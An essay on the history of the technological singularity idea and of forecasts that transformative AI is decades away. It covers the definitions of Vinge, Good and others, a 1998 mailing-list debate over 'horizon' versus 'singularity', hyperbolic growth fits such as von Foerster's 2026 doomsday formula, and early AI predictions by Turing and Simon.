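# Singularity or receding horizon: the record of forecasts that transformative change is about thirty years away

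## What do "singularity" and "horizon" mean when people speak of technological change?

A technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that earlier models of human affairs stop applying. Most people who expect a singularity think machines will cause it by becoming more intelligent than their makers. Forecasts of such machines go back to the 1950s, and many predicted that the machines would arrive a few decades after the forecast was made. Doubters compare the singularity to a horizon, which stays just as far away as one walks towards it.

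People have used "singularity" and "horizon" each to mean several different things. The words seem opposed because only a singularity has a date, but whether transformative change is "always thirty years away" depends a good deal on which meaning one has in mind.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or no longer well-behaved. The function 1/x has one at zero, because its magnitude grows without limit as x approaches zero. Physicists use the word for places, such as the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down.

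The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology comes from a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in a 1958 tribute to his late colleague. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Ulam's recollection that progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. This is a one-sentence paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of what von Neumann meant, and it mentions neither a date nor thinking machines. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term, which von Neumann certainly knew, for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If he chose the phrase with care, he meant something wilder than a steeply rising curve, but we can't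 tell from the passage whether he did.

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's definition includes skill at designing machines, but it doesn't establish how fast they would improve. If each round of improvement is harder than the last, the machines might go on improving one another for a long time without an explosion.

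Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, put the two ideas together. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said it would come about when technology created minds greater than human. He saw four ways this could happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" along with their users, people could become superhuman through close interfaces with computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. He expected rapid change by analogy with the difference between animals and people. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that a mind running such experiments much faster still would leave people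 about as far behind as people have left the animals.

Vinge distinguished his idea of the singularity from those of von Neumann and Good. He thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, which could produce a singularity without any thinking machine. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and expected that without it there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. Good had foreseen runaway improvement in machine intelligence but, in Vinge's view, had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

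Five years later, replying to a set of critics, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims. He argued that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that once it exists, progress will take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He took the word "singularity" from general relativity, where it marks a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and one needs a more complicated description. Nothing has to become infinite, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He credited von Neumann with the first use of the term he knew of, though later writers often credit Vinge with coining it.

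### The claims inside the word

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of those critics, found three separate claims in discussions of the singularity. He named them Verticality (change becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (minds far more capable than any human's come into being) and Unpredictability (nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards). If the first two came true and the third failed, people could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought the choice was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding each other.

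Vinge's replies partly settle it. He treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, so speed is not part of the definition. His phrase "less understandable" is also much milder than Bostrom's Unpredictability, which holds that the knowledge is impossible to obtain. Vinge admitted, though, that his intuition still favoured the stronger version.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

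| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely |
| Event Horizon | Minds better than human will make a future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a cleverer mind will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable |
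| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence makes technology, and technology can improve intelligence, which closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and superintelligence follows in a rush |

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims mostly conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the first smarter-than-human machine to predict the state of the world in 2099. On the Event Horizon view, he is trying to outguess minds better than his own. On the Intelligence Explosion view, his curve is far too slow, because by then humans no longer set the pace. One can combine the schools by extending the curve only until the machines arrive. Vinge did roughly this in 1993, when he based his date for their arrival largely on the trend in computer hardware and expected the known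 rules to fail after it.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected more meanings than anyone. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine:

- accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and pulls the economy and society with it
- self-improving technology: better tools speed the making of better tools
- intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still
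- the emergence of superintelligence
- prediction horizon: rapid change, or superhuman intelligence, makes the future impossible to predict from what we know now
- phase transition: society or life shifts to a new form of organisation
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings bigger payoffs and more instability, until there is a crisis
- inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops accelerating and begins to slow
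- infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time (a view that, Sandberg notes, few people if any find plausible)

Some of these meanings are close to opposites. A believer in the inflexion point expects progress to slow from the singularity onwards and a believer in accelerating change does not, yet both can say that the singularity is coming. Yudkowsky objected to the inflexion point because it seemed to him a definition with no argument behind it. Sandberg complained that the name had led people to assume that the theory contained an infinity and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He grouped the nine meanings mainly under accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, which is close to Bostrom's three.

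### The exchange of September 1998

The argument over the word "horizon" took place by email. The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how he tried to fix this by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology.

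Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen, had already proposed replacing "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". He no longer expected a single moment after which development would speed up infinitely or break off unpredictably. He preferred "horizon" because it implies an observer, allows many possible points of entry and keeps moving. He added that most people had already reached this point, because the coming mix of ever more and ever smarter people and machines would confuse them about equally whatever happened next.

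Once Hanson was satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", he turned the discussion on the list to timing in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998). Vinge replied on 16 September, repeating his two claims but leaving open whether the takeoff would be hard (very sudden) or soft (gradual), whether the singularity would happen, and whether anyone would recognise it. Hanson gave up trying to get a more precise claim from Vinge. In a reply included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues' (1998) selection of posts, he complained that Vinge seemed to mean no more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept.

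Michael Lorrey replied the same day, under the subject line *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, that a singularity is "the horizon of any man's vision of the future" rather than a destination (Lorrey 1998). If one extrapolates from Moore's law, he argued, the point at which things become incomprehensible appears to come closer and closer, but people also become more intelligent as they approach it, so they can imagine more. He illustrated this with a graph of advancement against time from the observer's present. As the observer advances, the curve contracts towards him, but he sees correspondingly further up it and still thinks of himself as merely human. For Lorrey, "superhuman" only ever describes the current ideal for improvement. He concluded that the singularity is always in the future and will never be reached.

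This argument depends on foresight lengthening at least as fast as the curve contracts, and Lorrey gave no reason why it should. It also works only for people whose own minds are improving, as he more or less said himself. He supposed that to people with far less technology, the internet civilisation of 1998 was already superhumanly incomprehensible, and its members were already beyond the singularity from their point of view. His "never" therefore applies only to people at the front. Anyone who falls behind will still face the incomprehensible, and Lorrey expected many people to fall behind and live on in niches and reservations.

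Within the hour, den Otter (1998) objected that if the singularity is defined as the emergence of superintelligence, or as beginning with it, then it is a real event at a fixed point in time, "for example 30 years from now". He thought this definition more useful. He also rejected the comparison with less technological peoples, because all living humans are one species and share its basic traits, while a superintelligence would be like a completely alien form of life. He was "not so sure" about the comfortable niches.

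In his example, "thirty years from now" identifies a fixed date only for a reader who knows when he wrote it. In 1998 it meant 2028, but anyone who repeated the same sentence in 2008 meant 2038.

Later in the thread, J. Maxwell Legg (1998) compared the singularity to a hunt in which a few riders pull ahead, nearly everyone catches up when drinks are passed round, and then the leaders pull ahead again. Emmanuel Charpentier (1998) agreed entirely with Lorrey but proposed a separate horizon for every domain of human knowledge or ability, with everybody constantly walking towards them. A single change that ended history sounded to him like a doctrine of doom, and he recalled that Karl Marx had been the last to announce one. Joe Dees (1998) listed the century's revolutions, from nuclear power and plastics to the laser, and wondered whether humanity had been in the singularity for some time and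 was now past the peak of the bell curve, with only refinements to come. This is Sandberg's inflexion point, but placed in the past. A few days earlier, Damien Sullivan had argued for a past date on different grounds. He said that companies and markets already produce things no single mind can grasp, so in terms of superhuman accomplishments, language, money, writing and law had brought about the singularity long ago.

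On 19 September Hanson forwarded another message from Vinge, *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"* (Vinge 1998). Vinge conceded that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred the word "singularity", and said that other posters had already made nearly all of his points.

He thought the change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee (or a goldfish) and a human. "Horizon" sounded to him like the technological horizons of the past, which the flexible human mind had been able to cope with. He thought this one would very likely be greater in kind, "though augmented participants might take it in stride".

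His other objection was that a horizon presupposes someone who remains the same person while walking towards it, which is a problem when change is large or fast enough. He offered two analogies. The first was the growth of a fertilised egg, or an embryo of four cells, into a child. One might say that the embryo has simply been enhanced, and the child certainly encompasses it, but the change seemed to him too great for the metaphor of a horizon. (He noted here that the rival word has the advantage of implying that change is ongoing.) The second came from distributed computing, where processes are fluid. If such a system is scaled up until some of its processes have human power or more, the notions of a persisting identity and a self become strange. He found it hard to see that as "us" just moving along to better things.

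The remark about augmented participants retracts much of the first reason, because Lorrey had been talking about augmented participants all along. The point about identity is a stronger objection. Lorrey's argument needs one observer who sets out, keeps pace and still calls himself human. If the being that arrives is not, in any sense that matters, the one that set out, then nobody has followed the horizon. The embryo example does not quite prove this, though. Most adults would say they were once children, and many would say they were once embryos, so a very large change is perhaps easier to reconcile with a single continuing individual than Vinge felt it was.

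### Two things that can recede

Lorrey and den Otter were not really contradicting each other, because den Otter was talking about the date of an event and Lorrey about how far ahead a person can see. The latter is Sandberg's "prediction horizon", the date beyond which a given observer can no longer usefully foresee events. Vinge accepted that phrase as part of what he had wanted "singularity" to convey.

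Even "foresee" can mean either predicting what will happen or only imagining what could. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 message to the same list, points out that people in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out, nor could people in 1898 predict 1998. Such failures of prediction are normal. On this reading, Vinge was worried about a horizon beyond which people could not even imagine the possibilities.

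Either the predicted date or the forecasting horizon can recede while the other stays fixed. Suppose two towns are each waiting for a bridge. In the first, the builder keeps to a promised date of 2030, and the town's planners can always forecast traffic ten years ahead, so their horizon recedes as time passes. In the second, the date recedes because the builder always says "thirty years", but the planners can forecast traffic only until 2035, when the old ferry's contract ends and nobody knows what will replace it.

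| Year | First town: promised opening | First town: planners see as far as | Second town: promised opening | Second town: planners see as far as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2030 | 2010 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 2010 | 2030 | 2020 | 2040 | 2035 |
| 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2050 | 2035 |

In the first town, the planners' horizon moves back ten years each decade while the bridge's opening date stays fixed. In the second town, the opening date moves back and the horizon stays fixed. A resident of the first town who complained in 2020 that "the future keeps receding" would be right about the end date of the traffic forecasts but wrong about the date the bridge opens.

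Vinge's picture corresponds to a third town, where the planners can see nothing beyond the opening of the bridge, so their horizon is the opening date. The town reaches that horizon on time if the builder keeps his promise, but the horizon moves back whenever he postpones the opening. This may be why people so easily confuse the horizon with the event.

The *arrival date* of a forecast is the calendar year in which the event is predicted to happen. The *distance* is the number of years from the making of the forecast to the arrival date. With a receding horizon, the distance is always thirty years, so the arrival date slips by a year every year. Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making claims like his for thirty years. To avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge therefore also gave calendar years in his 1993 forecast,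 saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

A *median forecast*, unlike a range such as Vinge's, is the single date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Somebody who sees a one in ten chance by 2040 and a one in two chance by 2055 has a median of 2055. If 2055 passes without the event, that alone doesn't show the forecaster made a mistake, because they gave even odds of that outcome. But if the medians of many successive forecasters all pass without the event, that suggests the forecasts tend to be too early.

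Most of the recorded forecasts concern *human-level AI*, a machine able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters and surveys define it differently, so a date means little without its definition. Human-level AI is also not yet a singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires something greater than human. Vinge thought the step from one to the other would be easy. Most people he spoke to agreed, and their doubts were about reaching human-level AI in the first place. Max More, a philosopher and another of the thirteen commentators, had no doubt that human-level AI would come at some point, but he had considerable doubt that anything drastically superhuman would quickly follow.

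## Do the curves of past growth point to a date?

Some forecasters date the singularity by fitting a curve to past growth in population, economic output or computing power and finding the year in which the curve goes to infinity. Hyperbolic curves have such a year, unlike exponential curves, which can look much the same on an ordinary graph.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant percentage per year. Its formula is y = e^(rt), where t is time and r is the growth rate. To find the value s years later, replace t with t + s:

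e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) · e^(rt)

Exponential growth at rate r multiplies a quantity by e^(rs) over any period of length s, whenever the period starts, so moving along the curve only rescales it. For example, something that grows by 7% a year doubles about every ten years. Its graph from 1910 to 2010 has the same shape as its graph from 1900 to 2000, with the numbers on the vertical axis roughly doubled. Both graphs are nearly flat for most of their length and then rise steeply near the right-hand edge, because the largest numbers are there. The curve has no special point, and it doesn't become infinite at any finite date.

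In *hyperbolic growth* the percentage itself rises with size. The simplest case is dy/dt = k·y², where k is a constant. Dividing by y shows that the yearly growth rate is k·y, so whenever y doubles, the growth rate doubles too. The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow 1/y, which falls by the same amount, k, every year. Anything that falls in a straight line like this must reach zero on a definite date. If we call that date t*, then

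y = 1/(k(t* − t))

and y becomes infinite at t*. Each doubling takes half of the time that is left. With a century to go, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, then twelve and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into the hundred years. An observer with a century to go and an observer with ten years to go will calculate the same calendar year for t*.

The square in the equation isn't essential. Sandberg reviews models in which knowledge, X, grows according to dX/dt = g·X^φ. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, but any value above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. A small error in estimating φ can move the date by centuries. If X is growing by 2% a year today, it becomes infinite in 50 years when φ is 2, in 100 years when φ is 1.5, and in 500 years when φ is 1.1.

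### Kelly's argument

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against the singularity. His main target was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had charted exponential progress in one technology after another. Kelly pointed out that on ordinary axes, the near-vertical part of an exponential is always at the end of the data, so someone who had drawn the same graph a century or a millennium earlier would also have seen progress taking off in their own time. He reposted the piece twenty years later, saying he still thought the singularity was an illusion that would always seem about to happen.

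Philip Winston redrew the curve several times to illustrate this, and Kelly combined the drawings into one picture. In the first drawing, the curve looks vertical thirty years from now. Winston then extends the same curve by ten years. The part that had looked vertical is now nearly flat, and a later part looks vertical instead. The same thing happens however many times he extends the curve. In the last drawing he uses a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, and the exponential becomes a straight line with no steep part.

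Kelly and Winston are right about exponentials, but their argument fails for hyperbolic curves. Winston couldn't continue a hyperbola for ten years past t*, because the curve goes to infinity at t*. A hyperbola also bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, so anyone with good enough data can plot it on that scale to check whether Kelly's argument applies.

Kelly also had two reasons that don't depend on graphs. The first was that people can't notice such a transition from inside it. He imagined a caveman trying and failing to explain to his friends that they are all *talking*. This is plausible for something as slow as the origin of language, but Vinge thought the singularity might take only months, and people would probably notice that. Kelly also doubted that humans are clever enough to make a mind that could make a cleverer one. He observed that a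 chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant and still can't do this. The example illustrates that being much smarter than another animal isn't sufficient, but it isn't evidence that humans aren't clever enough.

### Kurzweil's milestone chart

Kelly's favourite example was Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in the history of life and technology rather than the growth of a quantity. The horizontal axis gives the number of years between each event and the present, and the vertical axis gives the number of years until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so the more recent events are closer together.

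The chart stopped about thirty years before the present. Kevin Drum, a blogger for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line to the present day and found that, on this evidence, the singularity was happening now. It could hardly have come out otherwise. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so "now" lies infinitely far to the right, and a line that keeps sloping down towards it implies gaps of a year, then a day, then a second. Kelly concluded that if Benjamin Franklin had made such a chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. (Franklin had been dead for ten years by then, but the argument doesn't depend on him.)

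Kelly wrongly treats the chart as showing exponential growth. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the time remaining, the gaps shrink by a constant factor with each event rather than each century, and the events converge on a definite date, as the doublings of a hyperbola do. To test whether Franklin would have got a straight line, suppose that each gap is half as long as the one before and that the events converge on the year 2000.

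| Year of event | Years until next event | Years before 2000 | Years before 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 1000 | 500 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 1500 | 250 | 500 | 300 |

For an observer in 2000, each gap is exactly half the distance to the present, so the points form a straight line. For an observer in 1800, the gaps are 56%, 63% and 83% of the distance, so the line flattens. He could work out from the halving gaps that the events would converge in 2000 rather than in his own time. Kelly's claim about Franklin is therefore false if the list of events is fixed.

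But neither Franklin nor Kurzweil had a fixed list of events to chart. Franklin would have included recent events that seemed important in 1800 but that a chart-maker today would leave out, and these would have made his line straighter. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose milestones Kurzweil drew on, objected that choosing milestones is a matter of judgement. Sandberg lists Modis among those who expect change to slow down after an inflexion point.

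The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in his own list of milestones, with the gaps shrinking towards about 2040. He suggested that people may give roughly the same amount of memory to the last ten years, the last hundred and the last thousand. If so, the highlights anyone picks from memory will be closer together near the present, even if history has moved at a steady pace. Readers can't tell from a chart of milestones whether the acceleration is real or an effect of memory.

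A good reply to Schmidhuber is that world population and economic output have also grown faster and faster, and these are quantities people can count rather than lists of highlights. The oldest figures, however, are rough reconstructions.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic fit is to human population. On 4 November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Researchers who studied animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at feeding and protecting itself. In their model, the growth rate therefore rises with population.

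They fitted the resulting equation to 24 published estimates of world population, which ranged from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the simple hyperbola above. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The paper also claims that earlier observers could have predicted the same date using this formula and the figures of their day, Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It doesn't show the calculations, and Charlemagne had no statistics on world population. But if the claim is right, this is the reverse of Kelly's story about Franklin, because the date stays fixed while later observers estimate it more precisely.

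Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says von Foerster picked 13 November as a joke because it was his birthday. Cohen adds that the margin of error in von Foerster's article is five and a half years either way.

One can check the formula against what happened (in billions of people, with the actual figures rounded):

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
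|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Even if we move the date when the population becomes infinite five and a half years later, to the end of the margin of error, and keep the other constants, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, roughly four times the actual population.

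Sources differ slightly on when the formula failed. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, found that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. The table suggests that both describe the same crossing. Population was somewhat above the curve in 1960 and at first rose further above it, because in the late 1960s it was growing by about 2% a year while the formula gave only about 1.7%. Then real growth slowed while the formula's growth rate kept climbing, and the curve caught up in the mid-1990s. The real growth rate had begun to fall long before the totals looked wrong. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the article came out.

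The formula also fails when extended into the past. Its own authors calculated that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

### Why population left the curve

A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg summarises, helps to explain why the formula worked for so long and why it stopped working. Kremer assumes that a larger population contains more people with good ideas, and that new technology builds on existing technology. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Kremer also assumes that output per person stays at subsistence level, so when better technology raises output, all the extra output supports extra people. Population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, which again gives the equation dy/dt = k·y².

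The link between output and population growth broke in the twentieth century, when richer families did not have more children and in most countries had far fewer. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slower population growth prevented a singularity, because technological progress had depended on a growing supply of people. He thinks artificial intelligence might restore the loop, since money could then pay for AI researchers without the need for more people.

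Even without such machines, slower population growth need not slow technology. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, whom Sandberg also discusses, thinks humanity has shifted from having many short-lived children to having fewer who live longer. Parents and schools invest more in each child, who can then contribute more, so technology might keep accelerating after population stops doing so. This is possible, but the population figures no longer support it, so the evidence would have to come from technology itself.

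Demographers objected to the article from the start. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recalls one objection, that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That is true but rules out very little, because the formula's doubling time falls below nine months only in 2025, when it already gives more than 100 billion people. Two years after publication, the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events had shown it to be unreliable. Its totals in fact stayed reasonable for another thirty years, which perhaps makes it a better warning to forecasters than a quick failure would have been.

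As the date approached, people disagreed about whether von Foerster's prediction was a mistake and, if so, what kind. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that the economist Javier Birchenall, who had written about von Foerster's article in *Science*, thinks the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster had turned a passing demographic pattern into a timeless law. The newspaper also quotes the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, who told the Austria Press Agency that the model matches the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied to Birchenall that von Foerster's article was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha thinks von Foerster expected society to regulate itself before 2026.

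The 1960 article gives Rocha some support. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it keeps growing as it has in the past two millennia, and the authors call for a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population. They estimated that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), although population is still rising.

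But when mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the article ridiculous, the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. Von Foerster's papers make his intentions even harder to judge. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern describes how von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter and then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke.

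Whatever he intended, the article shows that a good fit to past data guarantees little about the future. Growth had stayed close to a hyperbola for centuries, then departed from it within about a generation, and nothing in the formula indicated that this would happen.

### Later fits

In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette applied similar methods to world population, world output and stock-market indices. They fitted curves that reach infinity at a particular date, and allowed growth to swing above and below the curve, with the swings getting quicker as the date approaches. They estimated the date as 2052, give or take ten years.

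In 2000 Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate about Vinge, fitted a different kind of curve to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found that they fit a sequence of exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry. In each of these *growth modes*, output grew roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before and increased by a factor of a few hundred. If the pattern holds, a new mode might begin within the next century, with the economy doubling in days or weeks. Hanson thought the evidence for this was weak because it rests on only a few transitions. His curve never becomes infinite, so it has no t*. Kelly's argument applies within each mode, where growth is exponential, but not to the jumps between modes.

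David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, revisited hyperbolic growth in 2020. He used estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC and an equation much like the one with φ above. He added random shocks, so his model produces a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. In the model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

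The three hyperbolic fits put infinity 66 years ahead in 1960, 51 years ahead in 2001 and 27 years ahead in 2020. Taken at face value, the time remaining is shrinking, whereas a receding horizon would stay about as far away. But the fits measure different things, and population has already missed its date. Output is not obviously on course either, because a hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, and the world economy grew faster in the 1960s than in any decade since. Roodman's model allows for random shocks, so it can accommodate a few slow decades, but the longer growth fails to speed up, the less reason there is to expect it to return to the curve.

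None of these authors believed that people or goods would become infinite. Some economists think the infinity is enough to disqualify a model. Two whom Sandberg cites require that knowledge neither become infinite in finite time nor start from zero at a finite date in the past, and they show that only exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for all time. It may describe the present and the near future well, then stop applying because something it left out becomes important. Johansen and Sornette likewise wrote that a singularity in the equations "foreshadow[s] an important transition or change of regime".

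This reading is sensible, but it removes most of what made the date interesting. Population did undergo a change of regime, but it was a slowdown and came some sixty years before t*. If growth really has been hyperbolic, t* is only a deadline by which it must leave the curve. The fit doesn't show whether growth will end in a crash, level off or give way to something stranger.

The political scientist Rein Taagepera built a model that illustrates this. Sandberg describes how population, technology and resources in the model first grow hyperbolically, and what happens next depends on which limit they reach first. If resources run short, population levels off and probably declines. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues for a while. If population becomes very large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but never infinite.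 The shift from one pattern to another can happen very quickly.

### Which curve to watch

Alexander Chislenko, a commentator in Hanson's 1998 debate, was suspicious of how people choose which quantity to plot. He recalled that they first watched the population explosion, then turned to energy consumption when population growth slowed. When energy growth slowed too, they turned to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. He thought it natural that we pay most attention to whatever is just about to peak, because its growth is the most exciting. All of history then looks like preparation for that quantity's explosion, and we forget that we were recently just as excited about another.

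If Chislenko is right, the predicted date of the singularity could keep moving later, even though each curve points to a fixed date. Each time one curve flattens, people pick another that points to a later date.

Kurzweil would instead describe the same history through his "law of accelerating returns". As Sandberg sets it out, the law holds that any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth until it reaches its limits, and that a new method then takes over, so old curves are supposed to flatten. One can check whether the same quantity, such as the computation a dollar buys, keeps growing as the methods change. In Kurzweil's account it does, whereas in Chislenko's examples people had to switch to a different quantity. Computing fits Kurzweil's account well, since its growth survived several changes of hardware, but population, energy use and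 space travel fit Chislenko's better.

A plain exponential can still yield a date if one adds a threshold. Savings that grow by 5% a year have no special point on their curve, but in some year they will reach the price of a particular house. Kurzweil reached his dates for machine intelligence partly this way, by estimating the processing power of the brain and asking when computers would match it. Winston's redrawn graphs don't undermine this method, because redrawing the axes doesn't change the year in which computers reach that estimate.

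The forecast then depends on whether the threshold is the right one. Chislenko supposed that programmers in 1998 could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and that forty years later they would have a million times the memory and speed. Without better designs, he said, they would only be able to model many insects at very high speed.

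## Who said it was about thirty years away, and on what grounds?

Few of the best-known forecasters said thirty years. AI pioneers mostly said about twenty, and later forecasts based on the price of computers ranged from ten to forty. But Vinge wrote "thirty years" in 1993, and in 1999 Kurzweil also put human-level AI thirty years away.

### The first guesses

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

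Turing based his forecast on a rough calculation. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that only a small part of this storage was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He expected engineers to manage the memory, so the hard part was writing the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could fill the memory in fifty years if they worked every day and threw nothing away. He hoped it would be quicker to build something like a child's mind and teach it. His target was modest, since a machine can fool strangers for five minutes without being able to do most of the work people do.

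Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who helped write some of the first AI programs, made bolder forecasts. In a 1957 talk he said a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date this remark to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, and so move his deadline from 1980 to 1985.

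Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job without being better at it than machines. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast, more gets done when the machine does the accounts and the person digs the ditches. Simon's remark is therefore consistent with machines that can do everything. His description of the jobs people would have afterwards does suggest that he expected such machines to arrive without much upheaval.

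Simon based his forecast on machines that "think", "learn" and "create", which he said already existed and were improving fast. Many of his colleagues also believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence. They gave much less thought to perception. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Simon's claim that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. The roboticist Hans Moravec later called this approach a giant mistake. In Hanson and Moravec's (1998) exchange of comments, he argued that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that early researchers had tried to capture only the conscious surface.

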